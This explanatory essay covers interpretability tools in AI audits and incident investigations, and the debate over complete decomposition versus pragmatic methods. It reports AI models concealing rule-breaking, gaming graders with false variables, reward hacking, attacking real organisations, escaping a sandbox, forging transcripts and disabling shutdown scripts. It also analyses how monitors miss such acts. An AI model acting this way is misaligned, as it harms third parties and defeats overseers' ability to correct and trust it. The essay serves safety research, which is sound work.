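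Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often their NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero, so random confabulation can't explain the pattern. The Russian transcript mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

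This pattern made them suspect the training data, where they found the half-translated examples described earlier. The NLA helped them decide where to look. A short script that compares the language of each training prompt with the language of its answer might also have found the examples. However, someone first has to think of running it, so a tool that suggests the idea is still useful. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the whole problem.

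By April 2026, such checks were a substantial part of a release audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness, suppressing it inside the model, and detecting unspoken awareness of graders in training. Anthropic also used emotion probes to assess the model's welfare. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's actions.

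Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview injected code into a file to give itself permission for an edit, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and an activation verbaliser produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". The active features and the description agree, but the verbaliser might have produced the description from the code alone, as a suspicious human reader could. The transcript already showed that the model had broken a rule, so the internal evidence bears on the harder question of whether the model represented its own action as concealment.

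Anthropic now scores evaluation awareness the same way across successive models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure used in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

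Using one scale for four models makes the audit more repeatable, and with about 400 transcripts per model, a rise of seven percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate is a bigger problem. A score of 6 requires a judgement about cause, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that access to an NLA did not improve an agent's judgements about the causes of an open model's behaviour. cheema also objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Anthropic could estimate this by suppressing the awareness and running the same scenarios again, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

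The scores can still influence a formal judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites its alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is unlikely. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

#### The audit that missed Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic later built to reproduce this behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%.

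Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Better interpretability tools would not have filled that gap, because they can only analyze activations from situations in which someone has run the model. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

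### Reading transcripts from training

During training, a model can learn to satisfy the criteria of the program that grades it without showing this in its answers. In one transcript from Mythos Preview's training, the model used a macro although the task forbade it, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA descriptions that mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. A reader of the script could see that the variable was false, but not that the model had a grader in mind.

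Training produces too many transcripts for people to read them all, so developers have to select some. One method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview was to look for transcripts with unusually strong feature activity. This kind of screen controls the amount of reading but not the error rate. If a team reads the top 0.1% of a million transcripts, it reads 1,000 whether the problem occurs in ten of the million or in 50,000. The screen also can't find a problem for which the dictionary has no feature. Also reading a random sample would give an estimate of how common the problem is.

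Digital Applied (2026), summarising the Mythos 5 system card, reports that the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. The figure for actively exploitative cases was 6%. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as whether it added caveats, but not the code itself.

Anthropic based some of its most disruptive training decisions on ordinary text. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged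 more than 10% of the environments for faults.

The same account describes cases in which automated monitors correctly flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive and the environment stayed in training. The same reviewers would have to judge flags from a monitor that reads activations, and those flags would probably be harder to check than a broken test. Measuring such a monitor's miss rate therefore includes measuring how often reviewers wrongly dismiss its flags.

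Anthropic also found that, in a fraction of runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. This strengthens the case for reading activations, but as with the lie detectors described earlier, the readings are useful as an independent check only if training does not reward the model for changing them. When Anthropic built a classifier to catch escape attempts in training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

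### What Anthropic learned from its own incidents

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation.

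Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcript text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. It later searched 481 million, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. Anthropic used interpretability tools only afterwards, to help explain a handful of runs.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks biased reasoning and recklessness caused the attacks, based mainly on two experiments on Mythos 5.

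In one experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1%. In the other experiment, the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model reliably abandoned its original route only when a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

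Both experiments require rerunning the model but not reading its activations. The evidence from activations was weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the NLA descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic also used a template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. T-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

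The 19% has several possible explanations. The model may have had doubts that it did not write down. The word "real" in a description may only mean that something worked, as when one mentions a real payment page loading. Or the doubt may have come from the verbaliser, a copy of the model. It sees one activation, not the long transcript that biased Mythos 5. Fresh copies judged most of the evidence to be real, so a verbaliser might do the same with whatever the activation reveals about the text. Anthropic gives a control for the lens but not for this NLA count. Running the NLA on exercises that really were simulated would show how often it reports "real" when everything is simulated.

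Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. It counted an answer only if such signs appeared at ten or more tokens in each of at least three of five NLA runs. For Mythos 5, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) qualified. Anthropic notes that these signs may be innocent, because a model writing an argument for continuing will naturally produce activations about justifying continuation.

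The results for an unreleased research model, which had broken into another company's system, include a useful comparison but may involve too few cases. The model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, yet in 210 of those it continued anyway. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. If the comparison group was the 15 remaining answers, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no cases among them 48% of the time:

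$$\left(1-\tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15}\approx 0.48$$

Anthropic treats the NLA and lens results as inconclusive on their own. It trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most because its researchers have the most experience with them. These methods have biases too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described them as private and in 13% otherwise. The case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without the internal evidence.

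A separate incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one exercise 122 times with several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic examined the Mythos 5 runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. Repeating the exercise while steering the newer models away from test awareness, with random vectors as a control, could help settle this.

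### The OpenAI incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* summarises the OpenAI disclosure that prompted Anthropic's own search. Several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

According to Henry, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not occur in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found none of them in OpenAI's 51-page report.

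The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete them because they believed a scoring program would read them. METR found small forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Losing the model probably hurt the investigation more than the lack of interpretability did. Anthropic's best evidence came from questioning fresh copies and replaying edited transcripts, and the METR investigators could do neither. Without the model, they also couldn't recover activations from the transcripts. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the exact weights and the complete transcripts, which would let investigators compute activations from any layer later. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, compared with the 33 TB that Goodfire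 needed for activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking.

Forged transcripts would limit even that option, because the recomputed activations would come from text the model had not produced. Probe scores recorded during the run and stored where the agent can't reach them would provide a separate record. Each score takes up only a few bytes, but the developer has to choose which properties to probe for before the run.

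The incident is weak evidence that monitors need access to activations. OpenAI says its monitor for written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Monitors in production

Anthropic tested how its existing monitors would have handled its own three main incidents. The cyber classifiers are safeguards for its public models, and their figures come from probe scores on Claude's actions. Auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run. The offline monitor is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

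| Monitor and measure | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, actions flagged | About 1% | Caught, after the model described the harm | About 50% |
| Offline monitor without written reasoning | About 50% | No flags | Not reported |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When it wasn't shown the written reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. But the research model's reasoning revealed the attack, so always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would be a mistake. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would catch all three but raise more false alarms.

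The cyber classifiers did well, but they have the simpler task of detecting activity that looks like hacking. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity exercises because they would flag nearly everything. Distinguishing a permitted attack from a forbidden one depends on the target and on the information the model has about it, so reading the model's internal state could help.

Anthropic's production monitors already use such readings, although Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One reason to use them anyway is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2's improved silent reasoning and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

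An unreliable monitor can still be worth running if it catches incidents that others miss. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of incidents and an activation monitor misses 60%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 12%. If the activation monitor misses every incident that the text monitor misses, the combination still misses 20%, and the activation monitor only adds false alarms. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the NLA output included signs of reality in many of the places where the written reasoning included denials of them, which suggests that the errors may not overlap completely. But this is only one transcript, and nobody knows how often the NLA output would include the same signs in a harmless exercise.

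Probes such as those Google runs on Gemini are easier to evaluate for this purpose than free-text descriptions, because developers can count their errors on labelled requests. A free-text description has no fixed threshold, so a person or another model has to decide whether it describes a problem before it can trigger anything, and the monitor's error rate includes errors in that decision.

### Who can look inside

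Anthropic needed the model's weights for everything it did with activations. People outside the company can send prompts to Claude and read the replies, but they can't steer it, train an NLA on it or check an NLA's reading with another tool. They therefore have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its tools found.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give selected evaluators more access. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the July incidents has an initial term of eight weeks. It covers transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce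 and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

To read activations independently, an outside group needs more than access to the developer's office and documents. It also needs computing time, permission to run its own code on the weights, and someone who understands the developer's modified inference software. Without these, it can't repeat the developer's measurements, but it can still usefully examine how the developer uses its tools. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitors for embedded evaluators to test, including that the monitors cover every internal deployment and that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue. An evaluator could test the detection claim by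 staging attacks and counting misses, whether the monitor reads text or activations.

Outside assessors may also not be independent of the companies they assess. Goodfire is a natural choice for this work because it has more experience with large-scale interpretability than most outside groups. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire in recent months about a possible acquisition or partnership. If Goodfire assessed OpenAI's models, the prospect of joining the company would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing findings.

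Public bodies depend on the developer's cooperation too. The UK AI Security Institute can use vLLM-Lens on open-weight models to test the kind of monitoring that its December 2026 technical primer describes, but it needs a company's permission even to test a closed model's behaviour before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 for those tests.

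Anyone can study an open-weight model without permission, but large models need expensive hardware. Henry says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. For closed models, he suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead, much as Rakuten does to find personal information. This can show that a conversation contains an attack, but not whether the closed model recognised a test, because the activations come from a different model.

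## Whether routine use needs a complete account of the model

Every tool in regular use today works from a partial account of the model. A probe measures one direction in the activations, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a sample of them, and a dictionary leaves some concepts out. Researchers disagree about whether such tools can ever justify trusting a model with something important. Some think such trust requires complete decomposition, which means breaking the whole network into parts that people understand and explaining how the parts interact. Others think it is out of reach, or that safety work can do without it.

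### The argument for complete decomposition

The argument has four steps:

1. A partial tool can miss some of the model's mechanisms.
2. A mechanism that it misses may be the dangerous one.
3. Assurance that a model is safe therefore requires an account of all its mechanisms.
4. Researchers can produce such an account.

Few people dispute that partial tools miss things. Even *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best-known case against making complete decomposition the main goal, notes that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. The error therefore contains more than noise. How likely it is to hide a dangerous behavior depends on how much of the network that behavior uses. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase might use very little, but deceiving auditors for weeks would presumably take a lot of planning, which should leave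 traces in many activations.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two other reasons for wanting full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of his personal view. The first is that a model's behaviour may fit several explanations, including that the model is scheming. He compares testing behaviour to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. The second is that future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

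There is more disagreement about whether a complete account is possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind networks' capabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) spells out an assumption behind this aim, that networks contain implicit explanations people can extract and understand. If part of a network is just a mass of small statistical adjustments, that part may have no explanation much shorter than a list of its weights.

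Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that understanding neural networks is within reach. Researchers can record any activation, change it and repeat the experiment as often as their resources allow, whereas biologists rely on imperfect measurements. Networks also contain orderly structure that nobody designed. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a genomics model, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it can grow with the available computing power. The field is also small, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Goodfire's guess. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't show that the parts researchers can't yet explain are as orderly as the parts they understand. Goodfire says that nobody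 knows how much of a model's behaviour is explainable.

Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, makes the stronger claim that researchers don't have to build an imperfect dictionary first if the model's own neurons are already understandable parts. He retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easily interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

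Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The audits are preliminary, and he warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% is 66,000 to 131,000 poles. If 3% of poles were not understood and these were distributed at random, a mechanism that used 20 poles would have a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

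Understanding each of the 20 would still not explain what they do together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The article also includes three critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because a person could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still understand very little of the computation.

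Gao's evidence of progress comes from much smaller models. A 2022 study's explanation of how GPT-2 small names the right person in a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but they do this by training new models that are easier to interpret, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. One demanding kind of test replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checks whether the model works as well as before.

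### The pragmatic argument

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue complete reverse-engineering too. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed its approach. It now judges tools by whether they help with problems that matter for safety, and it recommends trying the simplest methods first.

The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring progress by reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had expected SAE probes to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands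 in for the real goal. For instance, to prepare for finding hidden goals in future models, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

Simple methods have often done well on such tasks. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. But researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and Nanda and colleagues could not investigate those cases because the models are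 closed.

Simple methods can also work best among tools that use activations. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to make such steering easier.

Complete decomposition has also been slow, and Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles. Superposition may spread a concept over several layers. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts compensate, and this self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. Agents also call tools and work over many turns, so their behaviour comes from many passes through the network. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, on which interpretability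 has made little progress. They are willing to leave the heuristics unexplained.

The team considers complete decomposition one bet among several, without claiming it is impossible, and wants researchers to judge it by results on tasks, like everything else. This is partly because the team thinks there is a realistic chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within two to five years of its statement. In that case, methods that take longer would arrive too late. Someone who expects AGI much later has less reason to hurry, though the team argues that frequent feedback would still be useful.

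#### Anthropic's change of agenda

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. The team had mainly aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what Anthropic needs now. The company wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will shape future models. Models' written reasoning may reveal less of their thinking, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Incidents such as Claude's attacks on real organisations also need investigating, and the findings often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven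 difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

These reasons for spending researchers' limited time differently would apply even if complete decomposition were achievable in ten years. The team also still does basic science, including work on describing model reasoning at different levels of abstraction.

#### What the pragmatists may lose

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging all interpretability work by task performance displaces work aimed at understanding. Interpretability tools take extra effort to build, but reviewers compare them with simple methods that don't, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, whether or not they explain anything. A reader commenting on the DeepMind statement argues that requiring research to have a clear route to impact within ten years might have excluded Newton and Darwin,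 who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

The team's favourite example, the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, gives this objection some support. It began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and the change in the model's behaviour then showed that the idea mattered. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind team allows for this by recommending a fixed period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a test. Lindsey's group also had early access to new commercial models, where interesting results are easier to find, so its experience may not apply to other researchers.

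### Why a clean result cannot prove that a model is safe

Some sceptics doubt that either approach could certify a model as free of deception. In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for a mechanism but have great difficulty proving that one is absent, because they may have missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's conclusion that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

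A calculation shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a serious hidden flaw, $m$ the chance that the tool misses it, and $a$ the chance of a false alarm on a sound model. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

Suppose one model in ten has such a flaw, and the tool finds it 15% of the time, close to the best rate for agents with an NLA but no training data. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.7%, while an alarm raises it to 63%. If the tool found 90% of flaws, a clean result would lower the chance to 1.1%. To rely on that figure, a developer would have to know the detection rate for flaws that a capable model is trying to hide, but researchers have measured detection rates mainly on flaws they planted.

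Complete decomposition faces the same difficulty. In a comment on Gao's essay, one critic points out that a perfect answer to any question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer. Models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The critic asks how supporters' goal would differ from the pragmatic one if they settled for a strong but incomplete argument.

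Nanda expects no current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, but he wants developers to combine every available method. He still values interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal", meaning that it may go wrong in different cases from methods that read text. If three tools each missed half of all flaws independently, three clean results would lower the chance of a flaw in the example from 10% to about 1.4%. If they all missed the same half, the chance would fall only to about 5%. As with production monitors, the value of adding an imperfect tool depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the others.

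### Where the two sides part

#### Can partial coverage support a bounded claim?

A developer may not need to prove that a model is safe in every situation. A bounded claim covers stated conditions and has a stated margin of error. Suppose a tool detects a share $s$ of the transcripts in which a model deceives someone, and it finds none among $n$ random transcripts. With 95% confidence, the true rate $r$ is then no higher than the value given by

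$$(1-rs)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

With 3,000 transcripts, the limit would be 0.1% for a perfect tool and about 0.7% for a tool with $s = 15\%$. Neither claim requires a complete account of the model, but both apply only to situations like those in the sample. This is why Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 missed the behaviour behind the attacks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating explanations similarly, as statistical estimates with a stated uncertainty that researchers test against rival explanations. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and standard analyses found regions "predictive" of social emotions in a dead fish. An auditor who searches a dictionary of features can get false positives in the same way. If each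 of 16,000 irrelevant features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing to track deception, about 16 will.

Supporters of complete decomposition hope that knowing the mechanism will let people predict behaviour in untested situations. Researchers can check this by explaining a behaviour on one set of prompts, predicting it on very different ones, and comparing the result with predictions from transcripts alone. Current partial tools did not help an agent with the related task of predicting which edits would change a model's behaviour, but that is not evidence that a complete account would do better. Another commenter on Gao's essay, a mathematician, raises the possibility that each region of the data has its own valid explanation and no single explanation covers them all, in which case people could have at most a collection of bounded claims.

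#### Will simple methods last?

The Gemini shutdown experiment worked because the model's written reasoning showed its confusion. Lindsey describes a trend in which newer models write out less of their reasoning. This is good evidence that reading transcripts will become less reliable, but weaker evidence that routine use needs complete decomposition, because probes and steering vectors are also simple methods and don't depend on what the model writes.

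Developers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they often label deception by reading the transcript. If the transcript no longer reveals deception, they will have to rely on planted examples, which may not resemble real deception. One of Gao's commenters argues that acting on a tool's signal rewards models for hiding from it, which limits how useful pragmatic tools can become. This happened in some of FAR.AI's lie-detector experiments. A complete decomposition might withstand this optimisation pressure better, because developers could find and correct the cause of a problem, but no one has a complete account of a large model to test this on.

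Developers could track the problem by testing the same probes on each new model, using cases where the answer is known but doesn't appear in the written reasoning. If simple probes stayed accurate as the reasoning became less informative, there would be less reason to wait for a complete account of the model before using them routinely.

#### Will decomposition get cheaper?

Labelling the parts is already affordable. Labelling all 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B would cost about $20,000, based on the rough estimate of about 0.6 cents per label used above for dictionary features. A team could also use the neurons without training a dictionary, as Shone and Dunlap did.

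Explaining the interactions between poles would cost much more. There are about 5.4 trillion possible pairs, and explaining all of them at the same price each would come to about $32 billion. Most pairs probably have no important interaction, so a good way to find the ones that do would greatly reduce the cost. But many mechanisms involve more than two poles, and the number of neurons needed per token has grown with model size in the families researchers have measured.

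AI agents could reduce this work more than a better dictionary would. Goodfire already uses them for interpretability research and expects automation to keep up with the most advanced models. The agents' ability to check explanations matters more than their speed, because a quick explanation that nobody can verify adds little to coverage. Another route is to build models that are understandable from the start, but Nanda and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that this would become cheap enough for the largest models. Gao hopes instead to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and use the patterns found there to make the next one easier. Comparing the work needed to explain GPT-1 and GPT-2 to the same strict standard would show whether understanding one model makes a larger one easier to explain.
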